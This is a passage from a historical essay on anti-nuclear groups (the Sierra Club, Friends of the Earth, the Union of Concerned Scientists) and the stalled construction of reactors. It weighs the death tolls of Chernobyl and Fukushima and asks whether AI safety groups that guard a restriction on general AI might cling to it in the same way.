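# Anti-nuclear groups and the stagnation of nuclear power as a precedent for AI safety groups

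## The argument from nuclear power and the background it needs

Nuclear power plants make electricity from the heat that uranium atoms release when they split. Utilities ordered many of them in the 1960s and early 1970s, while environmental and peace groups in the United States and Western Europe came to oppose them. Construction then almost stopped in most Western countries for several decades. Critics say these groups kept opposing nuclear power after the evidence on safety had changed, because their membership, income and identity had come to depend on opposing it. The same argument can serve as a warning about AI safety groups, the nonprofits that work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. A group that won a restriction on AI might also keep defending it after the reason for it had gone.

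### What stopped, and where

Hardly anyone in 1978 would have expected American companies to start so few reactors over the next 45 years. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, published by AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger imagines telling someone that year that the country would build no new nuclear plant until 2023. He suggests the listener would have suspected a war, an economic collapse or a police state. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency then in charge of nuclear power, had forecast that reactors would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000, down from its earlier forecasts. The actual share has stayed near 20% since the late 1980s.

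Heninger admits that his dates are not quite fair. They run from the start of work on one plant, Shearon Harris in North Carolina, to the completion of another, the third reactor at Vogtle in Georgia, on which work began in 2013. Utilities stopped starting new reactors during this period, but they finished many that they had started earlier. Average construction time had grown to about 11 years for reactors permitted in the mid-1970s, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), so plants from the boom kept opening into the early 1990s. The number of operable American reactors rose from 70 at the end of 1978 to 112 in 1990.

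A listener who knew how far reactor orders had fallen would also have been less surprised. Westinghouse and General Electric, two of the main manufacturers, took 115 reactor orders between 1970 and 1974 and only 13 between 1975 and 1978, according to The New Atlantis' *A Nuclear Renaissance?*. By 2003, American utilities had ordered 259 reactors and cancelled 124 of them, according to EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. Part of the surprise comes from the size of the original promises, which nuclear power never met anywhere, as the historian Daniel Pope argues in *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*.

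The figures by decade show the break. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, dates a construction start from the first major pour of concrete for the reactor building. The American figures up to 2011, from EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2011*, are for construction permits, which come before that pour and do not always lead to a plant. By 2011, regulators had issued 177 permits but only 132 licences to run at full power.

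| Period | World construction starts | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 137 | 62 permits |
| 1970s | 305 | 107 permits |
| 1980s | 136 | no permits |
| 1990s | 29 | no permits |
| 2000s | 53 | no permits |
| 2010s | 66 | 4 starts |
| 2020–2024 | 38 | no starts |

The four American starts came from an earlier revival. Between 2007 and 2009, companies filed 18 applications for a new kind of licence that covers both building and operating. Construction began on only four reactors, and the owners abandoned two of them "at great cost", as the nuclear advocate Jack Devanney writes in *The First Nuclear Age*. The other two, Vogtle 3 and 4, cost even more by his account.

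The nuclear stagnation is the long period, beginning in the late 1970s in the United States, in which most Western countries started very few reactors. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) describes four different national paths. France committed to nuclear power after the oil crisis of 1973 and still gets about two thirds of its electricity from it. The United States kept its reactors running but almost stopped building new ones. Germany got 30% of its electricity from reactors in 1995, decided to give them up after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and closed the last in April 2023. Italy held a referendum in 1987, after Chernobyl, and had shut all four of its plants by 1990. Outside the West, China went from three operating reactors in 2000 to 57 at the end of 2024, by the IAEA's count.

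Nuclear power's share of world electricity has fallen from about 17% in the mid-1990s to 9% in 2025, according to World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026). The association, an industry body, points out that nuclear output in 2025 was still the highest ever, at 2,702 terawatt-hours. The share fell because total electricity supply grew faster. "Stagnation" is therefore a fair description of Western construction, but it poorly describes the output of existing plants.

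By late 2026 a second revival of nuclear power was well advanced in pledges and permits. Thirty-eight countries have endorsed a goal of tripling nuclear capacity between 2020 and 2050. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026) approved construction of the country's first small modular reactor, a design much smaller than the usual plant, at Clinch River in Tennessee. On 10 November it issued a permit for four reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas, as World Nuclear News reported in *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). This was the NRC's third permit of the year for an advanced reactor.

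In late 2025 there were 71 power reactors under construction in the world and none in the United States, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Plans For New Reactors Worldwide*. Of the 11 reactors that builders started in 2025, nine were in China and two in Russia. The International Energy Agency counts ten, with one in Russia, and its *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that 94% of the reactors started over the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design. To meet the tripling goal, builders would have to start reactors at about six times the current rate by the mid-2030s. The industry and anti-nuclear campaigners still disagree about how nuclear power is faring. The World Nuclear Association sees renewed growth in its figures, while *Another miserable year for nuclear power as renewables surge* (2026), by Jim Green, a campaigner for Friends of the Earth Australia, uses the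 same total of 11 starts to argue that nuclear power is doing badly.

This history includes three accidents. In March 1979, part of the core melted in one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and burned, spreading radioactive material over much of Europe. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the cooling at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where three reactors melted down and hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings. The accidents differed enormously in how much they harmed people. All three happened after American reactor orders had collapsed, which is one reason historians and economists still argue over what caused the stagnation.

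### The groups

Opposition to nuclear power never had a single organization behind it, and the groups arrived from different directions.

Peace groups first campaigned against nuclear weapons. American tests in the Pacific in 1954 made the public worry about fallout, the radioactive dust from a nuclear explosion. In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament grew out of that worry. In the United States, about 50,000 women protested in 60 cities with Women Strike for Peace in 1961. Two years later, many governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. Nuclear power stations became a target only from the late 1960s, and some of these groups never gave them as much attention as weapons.

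Conservation groups were concerned first with land, water and wildlife. The Sierra Club was founded in 1892 to protect the mountains of California. David Brower, its former director, founded Friends of the Earth in 1969 after falling out with the club. Greenpeace fits the category less neatly because it also has roots in the peace movement. Its founders first set sail in 1971 to protest against a nuclear weapons test in Alaska.

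Expert groups relied on technical and legal skill more than on large numbers of supporters. Scientists and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology formed the Union of Concerned Scientists in 1969, and lawyers set up the Natural Resources Defense Council the following year. These groups usually worked by publishing reports, providing expert witnesses and filing lawsuits.

Local groups were made up of people who lived near a proposed plant and wanted it stopped. Residents north of San Francisco defeated a reactor at Bodega Bay in the early 1960s. Farmers, winegrowers and students defeated another at Wyhl in southern Germany, where the authorities gave up the project in 1975, and campaigners elsewhere took Wyhl as a model. AI Impacts treats Friends of the Earth and the Union of Concerned Scientists as outgrowths of local protest in America, but this description fits the Union of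 Concerned Scientists poorly, because its founders first objected to military research. A few national groups, such as the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, worked only on nuclear issues, as the local groups did.

These differences matter to the argument because the groups had different things to lose by changing position. The Sierra Club could have dropped its opposition to reactors and still had forests and rivers to defend. An expert group's standing depends on being right in technical disputes, which might make it quicker to revise a position or more reluctant to admit a mistake. A committee against one reactor has no purpose once it stops opposing that reactor. Critics who treat "the anti-nuclear movement" as one actor with one motive overlook these differences.

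### General and narrow AI

The other half of the comparison concerns a restriction on general AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work across fields. Narrow AI is built for one task, such as predicting the shape of a protein, spotting tumours in scans or forecasting the weather. The large language models behind today's chatbots are closer to general AI, since the same model can write software, draft a contract and work on a mathematical proof.

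Under proposals to restrict general AI, a government (or several by treaty) would usually forbid companies to train new systems beyond some level of general ability. Ability is hard to measure before a system exists, so most proposals restrict hardware instead, as AI Impacts observes. Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power, which is expensive and fairly easy to track, and at several stages of the supply chain only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. But a limit on computing power only roughly approximates a limit on generality, because a very large weather model could exceed it and an efficient general model might stay below it.

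Such a restriction would leave narrow systems legal, and most versions would also let people keep using the general models they already have. It would forbid the next, more capable generation, and so forgo whatever that generation might have contributed to medicine, science or ordinary work. Opponents of reactors similarly wanted to stop one way of making electricity while others remained. In both cases, the harm from keeping a restriction too long depends heavily on how good the permitted substitutes are.

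Only some AI safety groups want a restriction of this kind. PauseAI, for instance, campaigns for a halt, while other groups test models for dangerous abilities, study how to make them safer, or advise governments on milder rules. The warning from nuclear power applies to the groups that would win a restriction and then watch over it.

### Six premises

People with opposite views of AI agree that something went wrong with nuclear power. *The Enemies of Progress*, a defence of technological optimism published by From the New World, says that thousands of nuclear physicists failed to protect their own industry and that no amount of evidence will convince some opponents of technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. Yet in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website of their book, they write that the United States "essentially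 destroyed its own nuclear power industry" through onerous regulation, which they consider a case of regulators going too far. They still treat the episode as proof that a society can halt a technology. Heninger likewise takes the 1978 example as a sign that a long halt to AI need not bring disaster.

The warning about AI safety groups needs more than a belief that the regulation of reactors was a mistake. It is a claim about organizations and why they hold on to positions. Set out in full, it has six premises:

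1. The groups opposed nuclear power on safety grounds: they believed that accidents, radiation and waste put people in danger.
2. The evidence on safety later shifted in nuclear power's favour.
3. The groups did not change their position when the evidence did.
4. Money and identity explain why. Donors gave, members joined and staff built careers on the strength of the opposition, so the groups had become interested parties, bodies whose income, standing or purpose depended on the answer.
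5. Their opposition helped to cause the nuclear stagnation.
6. An AI safety group that guarded a restriction on general AI would be in the same position.

These premises are supposed to show that such a group would probably keep defending its restriction after the evidence stopped supporting it, and that everyone else would be worse off as a result.

Each premise can be false even if the others are true. If the groups objected mainly to the spread of nuclear weapons or the cost of reactors, the first premise is false, and better evidence about accidents gave them little reason to change their minds. The evidence may have improved on accidents but remained unsettled on waste. Some groups may have revised their views while others did not, in which case the third premise is true of only part of the movement.

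The fourth premise is a claim about motive. A group can keep a position for decades because its staff still find the reasons good, so a critic needs some sign that money or membership kept the group from changing its position when the evidence would otherwise have led it to. Showing that the group raised money by opposing nuclear power is not enough, since any group raises money by promoting what it believes.

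Without the fifth premise, the charge is milder but remains, because the groups would still have clung to an error, though one that had little effect on how many reactors were built. The sixth could be false even if the other five were true, because AI safety groups may have different donors, different members or a different relation to the evidence, and may be warning of a different kind of danger. It could also be true even if some of the others were false, because a group can develop a stake in a restriction whether or not the anti-nuclear groups ever did.

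## Why the groups came to oppose nuclear power

The Sierra Club once saw nuclear power as a way to protect wild country, because reactors were expected to supply electricity without dams that flooded canyons. David Brower, then its executive director, made that argument in the 1950s against a dam at Echo Park in Dinosaur National Monument. The club did not come out against new reactors until 1974. Two histories, Thomas Wellock's *Battle for Bodega Bay* (1992) and Susan Schrepfer's *Diablo Canyon and the Transformation of the Sierra Club, 1965-1985* (1992), trace the change through the club's minutes and letters, which makes the club a good case for testing the premise that the groups opposed nuclear power on safety grounds.

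### Bodega Bay

In 1958 the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E), the country's largest utility, began acquiring land for a power plant on Bodega Head, 50 miles north of San Francisco. The Sierra Club wanted the headland for a state park and objected that a plant would spoil it. Its objection did not change when PG&E confirmed in 1961 that the plant would be nuclear. David Pesonen, a young editor on the club's staff, thought arguments about scenery were unlikely to stop the company, and in 1962 he proposed casting doubt on the plant's safety instead. The club's directors were unwilling to challenge industry and government experts, and in 1963 they repeated that they objected to power plants only on shorelines "of high scenic value".

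Pesonen left the staff and took over a struggling local association, which had nearly 2,000 members by the end of 1963. The association warned that cows near the plant might eat contaminated grass. Sonoma County was dairy country, fallout from weapons tests was at its peak, and a reactor accident at Windscale in England had contaminated milk in 1957. Local creameries agreed to pay the association's legal bills. Doris Sloan, who led the campaign in the county, had joined because she was angry at a government spokesman who told a public meeting that the site was a matter for the industry and its regulator. But she told Wellock that most of her neighbours worried about safety rather than politics, and that a campaigner uses "the most emotional issue you can find".

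This is strong evidence that some campaigners chose the safety argument for its effect. When Joel Hedgpeth, a marine biologist on their side, gave honest testimony that damaged their case, Pesonen told him he should, just this once, have been as unscrupulous as their opponents. Pesonen chose the safety argument because it might win, but the danger was real. In August 1963 a geologist working for the association found an earthquake fault through the excavated site. The US Geological Survey also judged the site unsuitable, staff at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) recommended against building there, and PG&E gave up in October 1964.

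The campaign was awkward for the club's older leaders. Harold Bradley, a former president, reminded Brower that they had both fervently recommended reactors in place of dams, and asked how that argument would sound if they now called reactors dangerous. Brower replied that the country should "give coal a good try first".

### The dispute over Diablo Canyon

PG&E next bought land in the Nipomo Dunes, farther down the coast, which the club also wanted as a park. This time the company consulted conservationists first. William Siri, the club's president and a biophysicist who considered reactors safe, negotiated a trade in which the club would accept a plant elsewhere if the company spared the dunes. On 7 May 1966 the directors voted 9 to 1, with two abstentions, to call Diablo Canyon "a satisfactory alternative site". They attached conditions on marine life, the route of the power lines, and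 air pollution and radiation, which had to stay within licensed limits.

Frederick Eissler, a teacher, cast the only vote against the trade. He thought the reactor would be dangerous, and he later asked Siri to send the members an article on radioactive contamination. Siri refused, saying that few of them knew enough science to judge it. Most of the other dissenters cared more about the canyon. Supporters of the trade had described the canyon to the board as a "treeless slot", although only two directors had seen it. Martin Litton, a travel editor who sat on the board but had missed the meeting, produced photographs of huge oaks and an untouched shore. The photographs helped win over Brower, as did Eissler's questions about why the company wanted such a remote site and whether Brower had seen the evacuation plans.

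The dissenters forced a referendum of the members, the first in the club's history. The club's magazine, the Sierra Club Bulletin (1967), printed a statement from each side. Siri and the photographer Ansel Adams argued that the dunes were worth more than the canyon, that demand for electricity doubled every decade, and that the club's credibility was at stake. The dissenters replied with about twenty points on the coastline, the abalone, the company's promises and the folly of trading one landscape for another. None concerned a reactor accident or radiation, although Eissler and Pesonen both signed the statement. The dissenters had wanted five pages and got two, but they evidently did not think safety would persuade the members. They also warned that the club had gained at least half its membership by appearing to stand on principle, and would lose support if it began to bargain.

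In April 1967 the members backed the board by 11,341 votes to 5,225. Schrepfer interprets the result more as support for the board's right to decide and for keeping the club's word than as a judgment on nuclear power, or even on the canyon.

The dispute went on for two more years. Brower's allies won a majority on the board in 1968 and reversed the club's support for the Diablo Canyon plant that December. In April 1969 the members rejected Brower's slate of candidates by three to one and also voted down the motion to oppose the plant. Brower resigned the following month. His opponents had also accused him of overspending and of defying the board, so the vote was not only about reactors. The club's support for the plant lasted another ten years.

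### The moratorium call of 1971

Friends of the Earth, which Brower then founded with other dissenters from the club, opposed reactors almost from the start. In 1971 it sponsored a meeting in France whose participants called for a moratorium on nuclear power and the closure of all existing reactors "until the environmental and genetic safety of their operation can be proved". They also wanted a safe way to keep high-level waste out of the environment for as long as it stayed dangerous, which they estimated at up to about 1,000 years.

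This was nominally a conditional moratorium, meant to end once a stated condition was met. But the participants named no standard of proof and no one to judge whether it had been met, and nobody can prove that a machine will never fail. Brower's own view was stricter still, and anyone who held it had no reason to expect the halt to end. He came to believe that reactors demanded "an unattainable perfection of engineering and operation", and that even this would not be enough unless the world was also rid of saboteurs, terrorists and war.

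In 1972 the Sierra Club's directors voted twice not to oppose nuclear power. Brower, who came to one of their meetings as an ordinary member, urged them to endorse Proposition 9, a California ballot measure that included a five-year moratorium on nuclear plants. He cited doubts about the emergency cooling of reactors and called it immoral to create waste that would last half a million years. The directors took no position on the measure. They also decided not to oppose research on the breeder reactor, a design that makes more fuel than it uses, as long as the researchers considered safety and the environment.

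A little over a year later the board reversed itself. Most of what had changed in the meantime was news about safety.

### What people could reasonably believe in the early 1970s

The fuel in a reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt. An emergency core cooling system is supposed to prevent this by flooding the core with water. No one had tried such a system in a real accident or tested it in an operating plant, so the manufacturers and the AEC relied on computer models, backed by experiments on separate parts of the problem.

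In early 1971 some of those experiments, run in Idaho on a small model of a reactor, went badly. J. Samuel Walker (1992) describes them in *Containing the Atom*, a history written for the agency that succeeded the AEC as regulator. The emergency water ran out through the same break that had drained the model, and the contractor reported "little or no cooling". The model was a poor copy of a commercial reactor because it had one loop of cooling pipes instead of two to four, which gave the water fewer routes to the core. Still, nobody had predicted the result. One of the scientists said they were fairly sure they could flood a real core but could not "quantify the margin of safety".

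Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that the metal tubes that hold the fuel could swell to more than double their size, enough to block the flow of water. Industry tests had suggested a limit of 60%. The tubes could also turn brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees Fahrenheit, although the manufacturers had claimed that they would withstand up to 2,700.

The AEC tried to keep the results to itself, and at first did not tell the congressional committee that oversaw it. The *Washington Post* published the story in May 1971. The following month the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling before its own task force had finished its study, and Walker concludes that it hurried mainly for political reasons. The Union of Concerned Scientists replied that the cooling systems were "likely to fail" and called for a halt to new operating licences until the issue was settled. Some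 of the government's own scientists privately had doubts too, and the head of nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge wrote to the AEC of "the wide gaps in our knowledge".

A public hearing on the rules opened in January 1972 and ran, with breaks, until July 1973. Ford and Kendall (1974), who took part for the Union of Concerned Scientists, list the participants: the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a consortium of 18 utilities and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups. The members of the hearing board were AEC employees. The coalition included the Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth, and the Union of Concerned Scientists supplied its technical expertise. An author in the Sierra Club's magazine wrote that if the emergency cooling failed, an accident could kill or injure people as far as 100 miles away.

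Competent people disagreed with the critics. Charles Leeper argued in *How safe are reactor emergency cooling systems?* (*Physics Today*, 1973) that computer simulations, checked against a variety of experiments, gave adequate assurance. The AEC adopted new requirements in December 1973. A federal appeals court later upheld the AEC's refusal to close twenty plants or reduce their power over the cooling issue (*Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). The judges asked whether the agency had followed its rules and had not acted arbitrarily, which is an easier test to meet than whether the cooling would work. Walker judged that the technical problems eventually proved solvable. The critics were therefore right that the AEC had promised more than it could show in 1971, but too pessimistic if they thought further work could not solve the problems.

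Much of the argument was about whether to trust the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). People had reason not to, because Congress had made it responsible in 1954 for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. It also developed nuclear weapons. One activist compared this to letting a fox guard the hen house, which was a little unfair, since the AEC's staff had helped to stop the Bodega Bay plant, which critics tended to leave out. But the AEC had neglected safety research on ordinary reactors for years while it pursued the breeder, and then concealed bad results. Congress came to share the objection to the AEC's double role, and in 1975 the agency was broken up and regulation passed to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

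When opponents demanded the closure of all operating American nuclear plants in 1971, there were eleven, by Walker's count. A few good years at so few plants were not enough to show whether accidents were as rare as they were supposed to be. There had also been a warning in 1966, when an accident damaged the Fermi reactor near Detroit.

Then, in November 1973, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that government geologists had found an earthquake fault about two and a half miles offshore from the reactors at Diablo Canyon. The designers had thought the nearest major fault was 20 miles away. Geologists judged this one, later named the Hosgri Fault, capable of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake, but PG&E had designed the plant for 6.75. The first reactor was already three-quarters built. Friends of the Earth claimed that two oil geologists had mapped 90 miles of the fault as early as 1969 and that PG&E's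 head geologist had known of it since 1971. Whether or not this was true, PG&E had now chosen two sites on the California coast and missed an important fault at both.

### The resolution of 1974

The Sierra Club's board voted to oppose new reactors at its meeting of 12–13 January 1974, according to the minutes that Schrepfer cites, though some accounts give December of that year. The club's energy committee, on which Siri served, had advised the directors not to support a moratorium because every source of energy harms the environment. Brower spoke for a moratorium and called the issue a moral one. The club's president, Laurence Moss, a nuclear engineer, abstained.

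The text opposes the licensing, construction and operation of new fission reactors "pending development of adequate national and global policies" to deal with energy overuse and "unnecessary economic growth". It also maintains that opposition until the problems of operating safety, waste disposal and the "possible diversion of nuclear materials" to weapons are solved. The directors did not ask to close plants already running or under construction. This was much milder than the 1971 call to shut every reactor in the world.

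The conditions that were supposed to end the opposition differed widely. Engineers and regulators could make progress on reactor accidents and waste, but the spread of weapons depends largely on governments and treaties. The condition on economic growth has nothing to do with reactors, so even a perfect safety record would not help meet it. The directors also did not say how safe a reactor had to be, or how anyone would know when policies on growth had become "adequate".

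Many members seem to have understood the policy more narrowly. In a survey the club published in 1979, members supported it by 69% to 27%. According to Schrepfer, the question concerned waste, reactor safety and sabotage, but not economic growth. The club's magazine denied that the answers showed "a radical opposition to nuclear power" and described them as concern about unsolved problems.

The club's conduct in these years fits that description fairly well. In November 1974 it joined the Union of Concerned Scientists in a detailed attack on the AEC's new study of reactor accidents, which they said seriously underestimated the hazards (Brenda Gruss, *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*, *Harvard Crimson*, 1974). It continued to accept the Diablo Canyon plant, though it cited the fault there when it campaigned for a 1976 ballot measure on reactor safety. It turned against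 the plant in May 1979, two months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Up to that point the club had moved toward opposition step by step as bad news arrived, but this doesn't show whether it would also have changed its position in response to good news.

### From weapons tests to power stations

Other groups came to the issue through the 1950s dispute over fallout from weapons tests. The Greater St. Louis Committee for Nuclear Information grew out of that dispute. Barry Commoner, a biologist at Washington University, founded it with colleagues, and its scientists and doctors went on to question the benefits of nuclear power. The two issues were connected because weapons tests and reactor accidents can release some of the same radioactive substances, including the iodine that collects in milk, and because the US agency that developed the bombs also licensed the reactors. People who had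 heard officials play down the risk of fallout were not inclined to believe them about power stations.

Sheldon Novick, who had worked with the committee for years, published *The Careless Atom* in 1969. He wrote about accidents, earthquake faults and radiation, and asked for a wider public debate, but insisted that he did not oppose nuclear power in principle. His publisher ran an advertisement claiming that the Hiroshima bomb was "alive-and ticking-in Indian Point", a power station near New York City. A reactor of that type cannot explode like an atomic bomb, and Walker notes that the line did not come from the book. Advertisements like this linked nuclear power to the horror of the bomb, though its dangers were quite different.

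Greenpeace followed a similar route. Its first voyage was a protest against the weapons test in Alaska, and it later campaigned for decades around Sellafield, the nuclear site in north-west England once called Windscale. Sarah Millington (2026) recalls in *Memories of Greenpeace and its anti-nuclear campaign* that about 250 activists occupied parts of the site's reprocessing plant in April 1995, during international talks on the spread of nuclear weapons. Reprocessing separates plutonium, which can be used in bombs, from used reactor fuel. The plant was therefore an obvious place for a group that had begun by opposing weapons tests to argue that civil and military nuclear technology are linked.

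A peace group could also oppose reactors for local reasons. Mothers for Peace, a women's group in San Luis Obispo County, had protested against the Vietnam War. *Diablo Canyon, California* (Wills 2000) describes how the group began a legal campaign against the county's Diablo Canyon plant in the 1970s. Its lawyers argued about earthquakes and whether people could evacuate in time, rather than about bombs.

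### Safety and the other motives

The groups had at least four reasons for opposing nuclear power, and better reactors could answer only some of them.

Of the groups' reasons for opposing nuclear power, fear of radiation was the easiest to address with evidence and engineering. In 1970 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at the AEC-funded Livermore laboratory, said that routine releases from nuclear plants would cause thousands of cancer deaths a year. The AEC tightened its limits, partly to reassure the public, and manufacturers designed equipment to reduce the releases. Before radiation, opponents had complained mainly about the warm water that plants discharged into rivers and lakes, and by 1971 they were talking more about accidents. This sequence could mean that they had already decided and kept looking for reasons, or that they were responding to problems as they came up. Each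 complaint had some basis, and the failed cooling tests were new in 1971.

The groups also worried about the spread of nuclear weapons, because even a reactor that never has an accident produces plutonium. Friends of the Earth maintained that there was "no peaceful atom". By 1977 Brower, at least, saw reactor safety as a smaller issue than proliferation. He said that year that if the fight against proliferation failed, "all the rest is academic".

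Distrust of authority was common throughout the movement. Wellock argues that many of the Bodega Bay activists wanted a say in decisions as much as they wanted safety, and they had grounds for complaint. County supervisors had held secret meetings with PG&E as early as 1957, in breach of the state's open-meetings law, and had approved a permit despite 1,300 petitions from residents. Open hearings and an independent regulator could partly meet this objection, but technical assurances from the same officials could not.

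Of the groups' reasons for opposing nuclear power, opposition to economic growth fits the safety premise worst. Someone who opposes growth has more reason to oppose nuclear power if it is cheap and safe, because people will build more of it. Pesonen wrote in 1962 that "growth is the problem". Brower told the Sierra Club's board in 1966 that more electricity would promote industry, increase the population and destroy the environment. This fear had a concrete basis in California, where PG&E expected to need reactors at seven to ten new sites, most of them by the sea.

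Siri's position shows that people could acknowledge the dangers of nuclear power without opposing it. In an oral history recorded in the late 1970s, he said that a reactor would melt down somewhere within 25 years, that some waste would escape and that someone would misuse plutonium, but he thought the world would "survive it very well". He and Brower agreed about much of what could go wrong but disagreed about whether society should accept the risk. Better data on accidents could narrow that kind of disagreement without ending it.

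The premise that the groups opposed nuclear power on safety grounds therefore fits some of them better than others. It fits the Union of Concerned Scientists and Mothers for Peace well. It also fits the Sierra Club's 1974 policy change, which followed the cooling hearings and the discovery of the Hosgri Fault, though the board added a condition about growth. It fits Friends of the Earth less well, because no improvement in reactors would have resolved Brower's objections to growth and weapons. It does not fit the Sierra Club of the 1960s at all, because the club was defending scenery and most of its leaders thought reactors were safe.

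The opposition was also more conditional than its critics usually acknowledge. Walker finds that even in 1971 most opponents did not reject nuclear power in principle, and the Sierra Club wrote its conditions into its policy. The policy's weakness was that it did not specify how, when or by whom the conditions would be judged. In later decades, someone trying to hold the club to its policy could point to a better accident record, but that would satisfy only one of the four conditions.

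## What the safety evidence shows, and what it leaves open

Researchers usually compare the dangers of power sources by deaths per terawatt-hour, which is the number of deaths from a source's accidents and pollution divided by the electricity it produces. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what 95,000 American homes use in a year. Critics of the anti-nuclear groups often cite this measure because it makes nuclear power look far safer than coal or gas.

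### Deaths per terawatt-hour

The most widely quoted rates come from Our World in Data's *death rates from energy production per twh* (2026).

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Biomass | 4.6 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated the death rates for coal, oil and gas in 2007, mainly from European plants. Air pollution causes nearly all of these deaths. Doctors can't identify which individuals died of it, so epidemiologists estimate how much a given amount of pollution raises the death rate, then multiply by the number of people who breathe it. The wind and solar rates come from a database of accidents, such as falls during installation. Our World in Data bases its nuclear rate on the death tolls from Chernobyl and Fukushima.

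A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. At 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, it would cause about one death every four years. Coal plants producing the same amount of electricity, at 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, would kill 200 people a year.

The death rate from coal varies widely with the filters on a plant and the number of people downwind. Other estimates run from about 15 deaths per terawatt-hour in the United States to 160 in China. Lucas Henneman and colleagues estimated in 2023 that pollution from American coal plants killed about 43,000 people a year between 1999 and 2007, but about 1,600 in 2020, after owners had closed many plants and fitted scrubbers to others. The rate fell from more than 20 deaths per terawatt-hour of coal power to about 2. Nuclear power therefore has a much smaller safety advantage over a clean modern coal plant than over the plants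 of the 1970s.

The nuclear rate is also incomplete, because it counts only deaths from two accidents and leaves out uranium miners and other workers. Markandya and Wilkinson included workers and put nuclear power at about 0.07 deaths per terawatt-hour. The choice of death toll for Chernobyl changes the rate much more.

### The death tolls of Chernobyl and Fukushima

Two workers died on the night of the Chernobyl explosion, and 28 firefighters and plant staff died of acute radiation sickness within months. Children in the region drank milk containing radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. By 2005 doctors had found more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people who were under 18 at the time of the accident, and 15 of those patients had died. The UN's scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, attributes a large share of these cancers to the accident. It declined to project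 deaths from low doses because it considered the uncertainties too great.

Other UN bodies did make projections. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, attributed fewer than 50 deaths directly to radiation by then. It expected up to 4,000 eventually among the 600,000 people with the highest doses. The following year, the World Health Organization (WHO) added about 5,000 projected deaths in less contaminated districts, for a total of 9,000. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues then projected 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, with a range from 6,700 to 38,000.

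Critics of nuclear power published higher estimates. Lisbeth Gronlund of the Union of Concerned Scientists estimated 27,000 deaths worldwide. In 2006, Greenpeace put the figure at 93,000. Alexey Yablokov and two colleagues estimated 985,000 deaths by 2004, but reviewers objected that they had blamed radiation for deaths that had other causes. Death rates rose across the former Soviet Union in the 1990s, including in places that received little fallout.

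The estimates from 4,000 to 27,000 are based on broadly similar risks per unit of dose. They differ mainly in how many people with very small doses they include.

Nobody died of acute radiation sickness at Fukushima. UNSCEAR reported in 2014 and 2021 that it had found no harm to residents' health directly attributable to radiation. It did not expect a detectable rise in cancer among them. The WHO had been more cautious in 2013, estimating that the lifetime risk of thyroid cancer might rise from 0.75% to about 1.25% for girls exposed as infants in the worst-affected area. In 2018 the Japanese government accepted that radiation had caused one worker's fatal lung cancer. Jan Beyea, Edwin Lyman and Frank von Hippel, three physicists critical of the official assessments, projected about 1,000 eventual cancer deaths.

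The evacuation caused many more deaths than that one worker's. More than 50 hospital patients and care-home residents died during it or soon afterwards. Fukushima prefecture has certified about 2,300 "disaster-related deaths", from causes such as interrupted medical care, exhaustion and suicide. Not all of these deaths resulted from the nuclear accident, because the earthquake and tsunami had also driven people from their homes. A smaller evacuation would probably have killed fewer people, and supporters of nuclear power sometimes blame the deaths on fear. But officials had to decide while the reactors were still out of control, and a method that counts deaths from nuclear accidents should include those caused by the evacuation.

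### How far the ranking depends on the toll

The world's reactors have produced roughly 105,000 terawatt-hours since the 1950s. Dividing the various tolls by that output, with 2,300 deaths added each time for Fukushima, gives these rates:

| Chernobyl toll | Origin of the estimate | Nuclear deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Chernobyl Forum, deaths so far | 0.02 |
| 4,000 | Chernobyl Forum, most exposed people | 0.06 |
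| 9,000 | WHO, wider region | 0.11 |
| 16,000 | Cardis and colleagues, Europe | 0.17 |
| 27,000 | Gronlund, world | 0.28 |
| 93,000 | Greenpeace | 0.91 |
| 985,000 | Yablokov and colleagues | 9.4 |

The popular claim that nuclear power is as safe as wind and solar depends on a low death toll from Chernobyl. Nuclear power is less safe than wind if the toll exceeds about 2,000, less safe than gas if it exceeds about 290,000, and less safe than coal if it exceeds about 2.6 million. Even by Yablokov's estimate, which few specialists accept, nuclear power is much safer than the coal plants that Markandya and Wilkinson studied.

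Using the lowest death tolls also biases the comparison against coal and gas. The fossil-fuel rates consist almost entirely of statistical deaths, which researchers calculate by multiplying a small risk by a large population, and a Chernobyl toll of 50 leaves these out. Including them means using a toll of something like 16,000 or 27,000, which raises the nuclear rate to between 0.2 and 0.3, up to ten times the usual figure. The reactor in the earlier example would then cause about two deaths a year instead of one every four years, compared with 200 for coal.

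### The linear no-threshold model

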